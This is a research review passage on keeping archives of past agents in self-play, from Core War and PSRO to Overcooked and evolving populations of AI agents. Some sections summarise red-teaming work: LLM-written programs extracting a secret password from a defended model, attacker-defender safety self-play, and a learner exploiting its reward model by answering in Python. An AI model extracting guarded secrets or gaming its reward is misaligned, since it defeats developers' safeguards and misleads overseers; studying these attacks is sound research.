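Raising the history length, K, from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77 per cent. Generality rose over the rounds at every history length, including K = 1.

Both results make sense if Core War has a transitive part as well as a cyclic one. A run can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and still produce a better rock each time, so a rising win rate against outsiders doesn't prove that the run has stopped cycling. The archive seems to have prevented much of the cycling, but some of the improvement against outsiders didn't depend on a long archive.

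An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how narrow a warrior can be after only one round. The researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one of the resulting warriors could beat or tie with each of 96.3 per cent of these targets, but the average warrior could do so against only 27.9 per cent. Training against a series of opponents made the warriors more general, even when each faced only one opponent at a time.

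However, even the K = 1 runs had a form of archive. At the start of every round, the search received all the earlier champions as code to revise, whatever the value of K. K controlled only their use as opponents. Some of the gain in generality at K = 1 may have come from this old code.

The same store may also have made cycling easier. Suppose champion 1 plays rock, champion 2 paper and champion 3 scissors. With K at 1, champion 4 only has to beat scissors, and rock is already among the starting programs for that search. With a longer history, rock would also have to face paper, which beats it. The 77 per cent reduction might therefore have been smaller if each search had started without the old champions.

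The count of cycles is also limited because a cycle needs three decisive results, so a rise in ties would lower the count even if the strategies still countered one another. And because a new warrior fights all its opponents in the same battle, it can score well by outlasting opponents that destroy one another, even if it couldn't beat each of them alone.

Kumar and colleagues found that champions from separate runs grew more alike in how they scored against the human-written warriors, while their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Within each run, behaviour changed less and less from round to round. The researchers expected part of that slowdown, since one more opponent makes less difference to a large group than to a small one.

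The champions stabilized, and as they did, they beat more of the human-written warriors. But that set of warriors was fixed, so the results don't show how a champion would do against a warrior written specifically to exploit it, which is the test KataGo failed.

### Archives that a model can read

A neural network's snapshot is useful mainly as an opponent, but when the archived agent is a program, a language model can also read it and look for weaknesses. In *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (2025), Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues used this ability to build a version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) for checkers.

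The method calculates the archive's Nash weights, then builds a "mixture bot" that plays the archived programs in those proportions. The language model receives the mixture bot's full code, including the programs inside it, and writes several candidate programs intended to beat it. The candidate with the best results is added to the archive.

The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, each time starting with three programs and adding one in each of five rounds. By the end, the three original programs had about a quarter of the Nash weight, although they made up three eighths of the archive. This suggests that the newer programs were stronger, at least against other programs in the archive. But the experiment included no opponents from outside the archive and no runs without an archive, so it doesn't show what the archive contributed.

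Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, tested their programs against outside opponents and varied what the language model could see. In their main game, two players play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row, so a program can look for patterns in its opponent's moves. The outside opponents were 43 programs, mostly entries from past competitions. The table gives points per match after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

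| What the language model saw and did | Average score | Loss to the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No information about archived programs, one attempt per round | 135 | 614 |
| Descriptions of archived programs, one attempt per round | 130 | 67 |
| Code of up to five archived programs, with revisions | 160 | 38 |

Descriptions of the archived programs hardly changed the average score, but they reduced the worst loss by almost 90%. None of the 43 test programs were in the archive, so the benefit extended to programs outside it. AlphaStar's archive had a similar effect in a very different game, improving the worst match-ups much more than overall strength.

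However, the version in the first row could see neither the newest program nor the older ones. The comparison therefore shows that knowing something about opponents helps, but not how much the older ones matter.

Hennes and colleagues compared showing the model only the archived programs with enough Nash weight to showing it the five with the most weight. The top five generally worked better. They think this is because the Nash mixture often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program. The first rule would then show the model a single opponent, and the model would write a program that beats that opponent but is fragile against others. Lanctot and colleagues gave the same reason for making PSRO's learners play low-weight snapshots.

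The worst loss in these tests is only a lower bound on exploitability, because an opponent that could predict a program's every move would win all 1,000 throws. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's training data probably included material about rock-paper-scissors strategies.

Even with a good archive, training still needs a good way to search for responses. In a second experiment, the programs played 100 hands of Leduc hold'em per match, and their toughest opponent was always one that played a near-equilibrium strategy. The final mixture lost 19.6 points per match to this opponent when the model had one attempt per round, 9.8 when it could revise its program, and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves many versions of a program in parallel. All three methods showed the model the archive in the same way.

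### A store of ideas

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, used archives mainly to keep the language model from writing the same kind of program again and again. They compared four methods:

- *Vanilla* keeps one program per side and revises it after seeing how it did against the other side's program.
- *Novelty search* keeps every program that is different enough from those already in the archive, however badly it plays.
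- *Quality-diversity* also keeps new kinds of program, but if a program resembles an archived one, only the better of the two stays.
- *Open loop* shows the model the previous program and asks for a new one, without reporting any results.

The two archive methods show the model a program from each side, the result of their match, and several similar programs, then prompt it for something new.

The first test was a chase between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower target that can turn freely. Each method wrote 250 programs per side. Quality-diversity was the only method whose best pursuer and best evader both did well against the other methods' best programs, but the vanilla method produced the highest-rated evader. The differences between the best programs weren't statistically significant. Novelty search explored widely but had trouble producing good evaders, so keeping more kinds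 of program wasn't enough by itself.

In the second test, the programs tried to get a secret password out of a language model guarded by seven fixed levels of defence. All four methods beat the first two levels, and none beat the seventh. The table gives median success rates over four runs for levels three to six.

| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
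| Novelty search | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Vanilla | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| Open loop | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback made the biggest difference, since open loop did far worse than the rest. Quality-diversity matched or beat the vanilla method at every level. But the defences never changed, so the archive could have helped only by giving the model a wider range of ideas, not by supplying past opponents or preventing cycles. The methods also gave the model different instructions, so the archive may not explain the whole gap.

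Dharna and colleagues then had the methods write new defences. Within ten attempts, every method had stopped all 18 attackers chosen from the previous experiment. Even open loop did, so the task didn't require an archive. The task also tested the defences only against attackers that already existed. In the Go experiments, defences that stopped earlier attackers often failed against the next one.

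### Adding champions to the opponent pool

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, tested the archive as a source of opponents. In their system, FAMOU, a language model rewrites programs that play capture-the-flag between two teams of three simulated boats. Whenever FAMOU finds a new champion, it adds a copy to the pool of opponents that later programs must face. This pool resembles the hall of fame from evolutionary computation. *Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* also describes a language model that revises game-playing programs against a hall of fame.

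FAMOU also doubles the weight of the opponent that gives the current champion the most trouble. With five equally weighted opponents, for example, the hardest one's share would rise from 20 to 40 per cent and each of the others' would fall to 15. This serves a similar purpose to prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). In addition, FAMOU retests promising programs over 20 games per opponent, because its quick three-game scores were a poor guide to the longer ones. In early tests, the correlation between the two was only 0.11.

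The researchers removed these additions one at a time. The score combines win rate with winning margin against ten opponents, five of which the programs never played in training.

| Version | Score | p-value against the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.521 | – |
| Champions don't join the pool | 0.450 | 0.084 |
| No extra weight for the hardest opponent | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| No longer retests | 0.385 | 0.002 |
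| None of the three | 0.432 | 0.020 |

The score was 0.071 lower without the archived champions, but this is weak evidence that they help. Li and colleagues ran each reduced version only once and call the results exploratory. Three runs of the full version with the same language model averaged 0.505, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the difference could easily be luck. The p-values don't rule this out, because they compare results across the ten opponents, not across repeated runs.

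Removing only the retests gave a lower score than removing all three additions. That could also be luck, but there is a plausible reason for it. If three games decide which programs become champions, the pool may fill up with programs that won by luck, and later programs then train against weak opponents.

With its better language model, FAMOU won 62 per cent of games against the five unseen opponents, compared with 34 per cent for ShinkaEvolve, a system that never adds champions to its pool. Against the five familiar opponents, ShinkaEvolve was slightly ahead, at 78 per cent to 74. One would expect this pattern if a changing pool prevents programs from becoming too specialised. But FAMOU's advantage could have come from any of its three additions or from other differences between the systems. The researchers also matched the number of revisions rather than total computation, and FAMOU used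 more computation.

### Training the model itself

Several recent methods train a language model's weights through self-play without storing past versions. Their results show which problems an archive would have to solve and what researchers use instead, but they can't show directly what an archive would add.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) compared opponents for a language model learning six games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. The model played 1,000 games of each against itself, an opponent making random moves, or a search program at one of six strengths. The researchers then trained it on its successful and unsuccessful moves. Playing against itself worked best. The model won only 5 to 35 per cent of its games against the search programs, so it had few good moves to learn from. Weak opponents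 produced less varied games.

When the researchers increased the amount of data from the weakest search program to match the amount from self-play, performance fell, so the quantity of data didn't explain the result. None of the opponents was a past version of the model, but the finding suggests that a snapshot close to the learner's level would be more useful than a very old one, as in AlphaStar's league.

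*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies latest-only self-play to safety training. One model plays both an attacker, which writes requests meant to cause a bad response, and a defender, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the exchange, and training updates both roles together.

They prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every request is safe according to the reward model. The argument assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, so a defender can guarantee itself zero by refusing everything. If some request led the equilibrium defender to score below zero, the attacker would send that request every time. The defender would then do better by refusing, which is impossible at equilibrium.

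The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium. In small zero-sum games, plain training against only the latest opponent can circle the equilibrium or move away from it. Liu and colleagues anchor the model to a reference version of itself, which may help. They also require the attacker to start from a fixed collection of harmful and harmless requests. This should keep a range of topics in training even when the attacker would do better by concentrating on a few, and so give some protection against neutral drift.

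In their experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender gradually settled into a few patterns of attack, while self-play produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more varied. This is a reason not to train against one frozen opponent, but it isn't evidence against an archive, which would contain many opponents and keep growing. Liu and colleagues cite one method, by Wang and colleagues (a different Wang), that uses population-based training to defend models against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

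A further problem with language models is that their reward often comes from another model, which can be wrong, whereas the rules of chess and Go determine who won. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model write difficult instructions and learn to answer them. They too used only the current model, kept close to a frozen reference version. The model improved about as much as one trained on an existing set of instructions.

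In some runs, though, play eventually degenerated. With one reward model, the learner began to answer most instructions in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. The researchers fixed this by using the frozen reference version as a judge rather than an opponent. It rated the quality of each exchange, and they added its rating to both roles' rewards. Practice against instructions from earlier versions probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because the same reward model would still have favored Python answers.

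## Do past selves help when agents must cooperate?

In a cooperative game, an archive supplies partners instead of opponents. Training with old partners can keep a group in a poor habit, because an agent often does best by matching what its partners already do. But in the cooking game Overcooked, agents that trained with early, unskilled snapshots of other agents worked much better with people than agents that trained only with skilled partners.

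### How an archive locks in a poor convention

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a given player the same expected payoff, and the player can follow any of them without knowing which one the opponent has picked. With more players or partly shared interests, one equilibrium may be better for everybody than another, and players who follow different ones may do badly together. Fictitious play may also never settle in such games, as in Shapley's counterexample.

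Suppose two partners each choose convention A or convention B. They score 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both conventions are equilibria, since a player who switches alone scores zero.

Suppose eight of ten archived agents follow B. A learner that plays only with the archive averages 0.4 by choosing A and 0.8 by choosing B, so it chooses B. Fictitious play then adds another B agent to the archive, so B's share keeps growing. The table shows what happens if all current agents have discovered A but the learner still plays many of its games with the archive.

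| Games with current agents | Partners who follow B | Average score for choosing A | Average score for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.20 | 0.40 |

B, the worse convention, is the best response whenever more than two thirds of partners follow it. Here, training against the archive returns the learner to B unless more than a sixth of the learner's games are with current agents. An archive made up mostly of agents that follow A would keep the learner on A, the better convention, in the same way.

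Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) can even create a cycle in this game. A learner that follows A fails only with the archived agents that follow B, so PFSP pairs the learner only with those agents. If the learner then switches to B, it fails only with the agents that follow A, and PFSP pairs it with them instead.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) can also stop at the worse convention, B. If the solver puts all the weight on B, no policy in the game does better against B than B itself, so training ends.

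*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tested fictitious play and PSRO in a similar game, Stag Hunt. Two hunters score 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter scores 0 and the other scores 3. Over 30 runs, the average final probability of hunting stag was 0.47 with fictitious play and 0.23 with PSRO. The spread of the results suggests that each run ended almost entirely at one of the two equilibria, which would mean that fictitious play reached the better one in about 14 runs and PSRO in about 7.

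### A reference that changes only under set conditions

When partners and opponents keep changing, an agent's score can rise or fall even if the agent stays the same. Shi and colleagues' *Marker Gene Method* tries to make scores more comparable over time. Two populations evolve together, and each trains mainly with a *marker*, a saved member of the other population. A candidate's score is

α × score with the marker + (1 − α) × average score with a sample of current agents

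where α is normally 0.9. It falls towards 0.5 if the candidate scores above a threshold with the marker but below it with the current agents. This makes it harder to succeed by suiting the marker alone.

The method replaces the marker only if two conditions hold:

- The candidate at the 75th percentile has scored above the threshold for T generations in a row.
- At least one member of the other population has survived for T generations.

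The longest survivor becomes the new marker, and the higher score breaks a tie. T is one divided by the share of the population that the algorithm eliminates each generation, so eliminating 20 per cent gives a T of 5. Candidates play with the marker, so it is not an anchor.

In rock-paper-scissors, populations with a marker settled close to the even mixture, while populations with a hall of fame kept cycling. For the coordination games, Shi and colleagues used a search algorithm that replaces every candidate each generation, so none can survive for T generations. Their version instead stores strong past candidates in a small archive, draws each new marker from it at random, and adjusts the threshold automatically.

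In this version, both players almost always hunted stag by the end of training. But the same search algorithm did equally well without a marker, so the marker doesn't explain the success. Shi and colleagues attribute the success to the way the algorithm adjusts how widely it explores.

Another test of the method used a shared resource that can be rich, poor or collapsed. Each player gains in the short run by defecting, but the resource declines if both defect. With the marker, players cooperated 95 per cent of the time when the resource was rich, 98 per cent when poor and 92 per cent when collapsed. Fictitious play produced more cooperation in the poor and collapsed states but less in the rich one, where the temptation to defect is strong.

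The method's stability theory covers only strictly competitive games. In cooperative games, a marker can lock in a poor convention. Suppose the marker follows B in the two-convention game and all the current partners follow A. A candidate that follows A scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while one that follows B scores 0.9, or 0.5 if α falls to its minimum. Selection therefore favours B until the method replaces the marker.

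### PSRO for several players and mixed motives

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) extended PSRO by letting a mixture coordinate the players' choices. Its example is two drivers at a junction, where getting through is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10 to each driver. If the drivers choose independently and use the same probabilities, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 1/11. Both then wait 83 per cent of the time, they sometimes crash, and each driver's average payoff is zero.

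A traffic light that randomly signals one driver to go and the other to wait gives each an average payoff of one half, and neither driver gains by disobeying. This is a *correlated equilibrium*: a trusted device draws a combination of actions from publicly known probabilities, and each player sees only its own action. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the device before they see their instructions. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both definitions, but in games with many players, correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

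The extended method, *joint PSRO*, follows the same steps as ordinary PSRO, but its meta-strategy is a correlated equilibrium of the payoff table, which is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' archived policies. With a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one new policy against the others' joint mixture. With an ordinary correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate response for each archived policy it might be assigned, against the mixture the others play when it gets that assignment.

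Marris and colleagues proved that the method reaches the corresponding type of equilibrium in a finite game if the best responses are exact. Like double oracle, it must eventually stop because there are only finitely many policies to add, but in the worst case it takes exponential time.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the two-convention game, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium. But a solver that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would put all the weight on A, even if only two of ten archived agents follow A. An archive can therefore preserve a good convention that has become rare, provided the solver selects for high total payoff. If every archived agent follows B, the solver can't choose A, and training against B won't produce an agent that follows A.

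In Trade Comm, a small game where two players must discover compatible trades, the usual PSRO solvers failed to find the best outcome, but all the solvers that computed a valid coarse correlated equilibrium succeeded. These experiments used exact payoffs and best responses, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

Joint PSRO also requires the players to agree on an equilibrium in advance and to have a device that coordinates them. An agent meeting a person for the first time usually has neither the agreement nor the device.

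### Training with other agents' past versions

Overcooked has become a standard test of cooperation with strangers. Two chefs share a kitchen, put ingredients in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it in dishes. They receive the same reward for each delivery. In one kitchen, the chefs can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions.

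Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained without human data did very well with themselves but drastically worse with a model that imitated people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed this with *fictitious co-play*:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed.
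2. Keep three snapshots of each: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent.
3. Freeze all 96 snapshots and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners trained from different seeds can develop different conventions, and snapshots from different stages of training vary in skill. The learner has to adapt to its partners because they never adapt to it. Its network has a memory, so it can respond to what a partner did earlier in the game instead of using one convention with everyone. The snapshots here are past versions of the partners, whereas most archives for competitive games store past versions of the learner.

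To measure what the early snapshots contributed, the researchers trained other agents with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also varied the size of the partners' networks and whether the partners had memory. The table gives average deliveries per game across five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
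| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three stages, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The early snapshots more than doubled deliveries with the model of human play. Varying the networks helped only when those snapshots were missing. The full pool was three times as large as the pool of experts alone, but size doesn't explain the gain, because an agent trained with snapshots from only four training runs, 12 partners in all, still made 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained with 32 experts. The results with untrained partners are less surprising, because the full pool contained similar agents.

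Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent that had trained with a model of human play. They also delivered more than teams whose agent had trained without the early snapshots. People preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047). That human model had learned from half the data in 25 recorded games, so a better one might have changed the comparison.

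### Why weak snapshots make useful partners

An untrained opponent soon becomes useless for training in a competitive game, but with an untrained partner, the learner's choices still affect the score. In most of these kitchens, one chef can make and deliver soup alone, so a learner with an idle partner gets the reward if it fetches the dish itself and scores nothing if it waits for the partner to bring one.

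Weak partners also create situations that two experts would rarely reach, such as a finished soup left in its pot or a chef standing in the way. People do too. Strouse and colleagues observed that their participants often stood still, something agents trained by ordinary self-play would seldom have encountered.

A partner can still be too weak to learn with. In one of the kitchens, one chef can reach only the ingredients and dishes, and the other can reach only the pots and delivery point. A partner that acts at random rarely passes anything useful across the counter, so the learner gets little reward whatever it does.

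### What later work found

Snapshots of one agent differ in skill but may all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient way to score, so every partner in the pool learns to make it. When a person tries to make tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent interferes. Saving more snapshots wouldn't help, because none of the partners learned to make tomato soup.

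Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately looked for different conventions. Their method, CoMeDi, trains new partners to score badly with the existing ones, so that the pool doesn't fill with agents that play alike. In a study with people, it was the only method whose average score was significantly higher than an expert human partner's.

Some of the newest evidence casts doubt on how much early snapshots add. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared pools of separately trained agents with and without early snapshots. Its own method instead has a language model describe varied styles of play and write a program for each. The table shows each learner's average reward with the unfamiliar partner with which it scored lowest.

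| Game | Fully trained partners | Early snapshots added | Partners written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Foraging | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hunting | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

In Overcooked, both pools of self-play agents consisted mainly of partners that fetched onions, so the learners almost never had to do this themselves. They failed with a partner that left it to them. The new method's result of 31.2 also varied widely between runs, so the method wasn't reliable either.

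These results conflict less directly with the earlier gains than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Strouse and colleagues measured average performance, including with people, who can adapt when a partner isn't helping. Teiletche and colleagues measured the worst case with scripted partners and didn't test with people. Training with early snapshots may prepare an agent for clumsy partners but not for every division of labour.

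Other work supports training with imperfect partners, but not necessarily with snapshots. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that varied, suboptimal partners helped agents cooperate with people in a 40-person study. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives its training partners human-like limits on perception and movement. In its preliminary tests, fictitious co-play agents did worse when the method of generating partners changed, while agents trained with the constrained partners did not. Its study with people is still to come.

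Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that fictitious co-play also failed in kitchens that weren't part of its training. Their method trains six partners across many randomly generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late snapshots of each. The learner then trains with these snapshots in varied kitchens and also learns to predict what will happen next. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens new to the learner, it scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and three other methods, even though most of these had trained in those same kitchens.

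The agent also seemed to recognise its partner's skill. The researchers could predict from its internal activity, better than chance, whether an AI partner was an early, middle or late snapshot. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, but used the onion to complete another pot if the partner was a beginner. Performance fell clearly without the prediction task, so the archive of partners accounts for only part of the success.

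### Frozen strangers as a test

Testing an agent with its training partners can hide a failure to cooperate, just as testing a competitive agent against its ancestors can hide a weakness. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, instead use frozen agents only as tests. Researchers may train their agents in any of 21 games, but not with the *background population*, a separate group of agents trained for the tests. *Melting Pot* has about 85 test scenarios of three kinds:

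- In *resident* scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and must cope with a few strangers.
- In *visitor* scenarios, they are the minority and often have to fit in with the strangers' conventions.
- In *universalization* scenarios, copies of one agent fill every role, with no strangers.

Two of the games resemble the two-convention example. In one, all the conventions are equally good, and in the other, some are better than others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same basic protocol of testing agents with unfamiliar partners, without further training.

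Several agents did well in training and badly in the tests. In an eight-player version of Stag Hunt, some agents received the group's average reward instead of their own and learned to cooperate with one another, but strangers who didn't cooperate could exploit them. In a game about chemical reactions, agents of one type did well with their training partners and with strangers but poorly with copies of themselves, because some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

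The main score counts only the tested agents' rewards, so an agent could score well by taking rewards from the strangers in the background population. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much that population earns and how evenly the rewards are split among its members.

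## Could ancestral snapshots steady a population of AI agents under selection?

In each experiment described so far, a single research team trained the agents, chose their opponents and decided which to keep. AI agents used for work and business also change between generations, but many separate developers and customers decide which ones last. Frozen ancestors could in principle stop such a population from losing a useful trait, but they could also push every agent into the same exploitable strategy. Two small calculations below show how each could happen, but no published experiment seems to have tested the idea on agents in real use.

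### What decides which agents last

*Selection pressure* on AI agents is anything that makes agents with certain traits more likely to stay in use, be copied or become the starting point for later agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training a single model to the development of one organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to evolution. Competition alone isn't selection. Two sales agents may compete for customers for years, but the population changes only if their sales affect which agent people keep or copy.

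*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism. Its descendants are the models developers make by fine-tuning it or by *distilling* it (training a new model to imitate it). A population of models evolves in Darwin's sense if, among other conditions, success in use makes a model more likely to have descendants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly counts each cycle of improvement as a generation and each modified model or agent as offspring.

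Agents can inherit as little as a paragraph of instructions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 language-model agents with different instructions sell answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In a control condition, the copied instructions come from a randomly chosen agent, so profit doesn't affect which instructions spread. The paper reports that the agents evolved undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward.

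*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models selection by customers, using 512 simulated users who run AI assistants. Less successful users tend to copy the choices of more successful ones. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix of assistants.

The same selection rule can have different effects on different models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a repeated cooperation game and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent.

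### What the proposal needs

Suppose a developer or regulator wants to keep a trait in a changing population, such as refusing to be exploited or describing products honestly. An archive of ancestors could help by testing for that trait only if four things are true:

1. The ancestors stay intact.
2. New agents have to play them.
3. The results affect which agents people copy.
4. The wanted trait affects the results.

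Saving a snapshot file is the easiest part, but it may not keep an ancestor intact, because an agent's behaviour can also depend on its instructions, tools and stored memories, and on outside services that may later close. In the simulated market, for example, an archive of old instructions would not preserve the old agents if those instructions were used with a newer language model.

New agents won't normally compete with their ancestors in the market, because customers stop using agents that have been replaced. A training system can require this competition, as Kumar and colleagues did with their Core War programs. To do the same with agents already in use, someone would have to run the old agents, pay for the computation and persuade or oblige competing developers to take part.

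The results also have to influence which agents get copied. If developers publish an archive score but customers choose on price, the score doesn't affect selection. Shi and colleagues could make matches with a saved agent count towards every candidate's score because their algorithm did all the selecting. In a market, the closest equivalent might be a rule that only agents that pass the archive test can be sold. Such a rule would exclude agents that fail, but it wouldn't favour one passing agent over another.

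Both calculations are this report's own and assume that these first three conditions hold. Each leaves out almost everything about real agents except who plays whom and which strategies spread.

### Too many frozen rock players

*Replicator dynamics* is a standard model of selection in which strategies that score above the population's average become more common and those that score below it become rarer. In the version here, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average.

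Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors, and r, p and s are the shares that play each move. A share e of every agent's matches is against frozen rock players, who never change and have no descendants. The rest are against random members of the live population. The average scores are:

rock: (1 − e)(s − p)

paper: (1 − e)(r − s) + e

scissors: (1 − e)(p − r) − e

The mix can stay constant with all three moves present only if they score the same. The three scores always add up to zero, so each must then be zero. Solving for the shares gives

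r = (1 − 3e) / (3(1 − e)) and p = s = 1 / (3(1 − e)).

| Matches against frozen rock | Balanced mix of rock, paper, scissors | What the live population does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Cycles around the balanced mix |
| 20% | 1/6, 5/12, 5/12 | Cycles around the balanced mix |
| 30% | 1/21, 10/21, 10/21 | Cycles around the balanced mix |
| 50% | None | Ends up all paper |

When 20 per cent of opponents come from the archive, the balanced mix for the live population contains less rock, because the archive already supplies some. At that mix, an agent faces each move a third of the time across live and archived opponents. The archive moves the centre of the cycle to this mix but doesn't shrink the cycle, so a population that starts elsewhere never reaches it. The product r²p⁵s⁵ stays constant as the live shares of rock, paper and scissors (r, p and s) change, which keeps the population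 on the same loop forever.

When frozen rock makes up more than one third of matches, the balanced mix no longer exists, because it would need a negative share of live rock players. Paper then outscores scissors by 3e − 1 + 3r(1 − e), which is positive whatever the live agents play. Scissors dies out, and paper then replaces rock. An outside opponent that always plays scissors would beat every agent in this population, but scissors can't spread within it. If half of each agent's matches are against frozen rock, a scissors newcomer wins half its matches and loses half, for an average of zero, while the paper players average 0.5.

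A growing archive doesn't lock the population in this way, because it gradually fills with paper as it adds snapshots of the live population. If half of all matches are against the archive, scissors can spread again once more than a third of the archived players play paper. But a growing archive doesn't necessarily stop the cycling either. If it ends up holding all three moves equally, every move scores zero against it, and the live population cycles as it would without an archive, but at half the speed.

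*Replicator dynamics with turnover of players* (2013) finds a similar effect when newcomers keep replacing experienced players. If 80 per cent of the newcomers start with rock and 10 per cent each with paper and scissors, the most experienced players play only paper. Unlike frozen players, these newcomers join the population and learn. At intermediate rates of turnover, the swings die out.

Other research suggests that far fewer unchanging players can be enough if they can also spread their strategy. *Zealots tame oscillations in the spatial rock-paper-scissors game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) simulated players on a grid, where each strategy could take over the positions of players it beat. Some players, called zealots, never changed strategy. When the other players moved around a lot or had random long-distance contacts, the share using each strategy rose and fell in large waves, and sometimes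 one strategy took over the whole grid. Making one player in 1,000 a zealot prevented a takeover, and at 5 per cent the waves almost disappeared. The results were much the same when every zealot used the same strategy.

The researchers explain that zealots block the spreading waves, which can't happen in the calculation above because its population has no spatial structure. A zealot that plays rock can also turn a neighbour who plays scissors into another rock player, whereas the frozen players in the calculation are only opponents. An archive might therefore steady a population better if people sometimes put an old agent back into use, or trained new agents from it, instead of only testing against it.

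### Keeping the ability to retaliate

Frozen opponents do better at preventing neutral drift, where a trait disappears because nothing tests it. The standard example comes from the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

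The table compares three strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, and *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Each entry is the row player's total over ten rounds.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
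| Unconditional defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

When there are no defectors, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation score the same, so chance alone decides which becomes more common. If unconditional cooperators make up a share z of the population, a rare defector averages 14 + 36z points. When z is above 4/9, this exceeds the 30 points that everyone else gets. The population can therefore lose its protection against defectors while both players still cooperate in every match.

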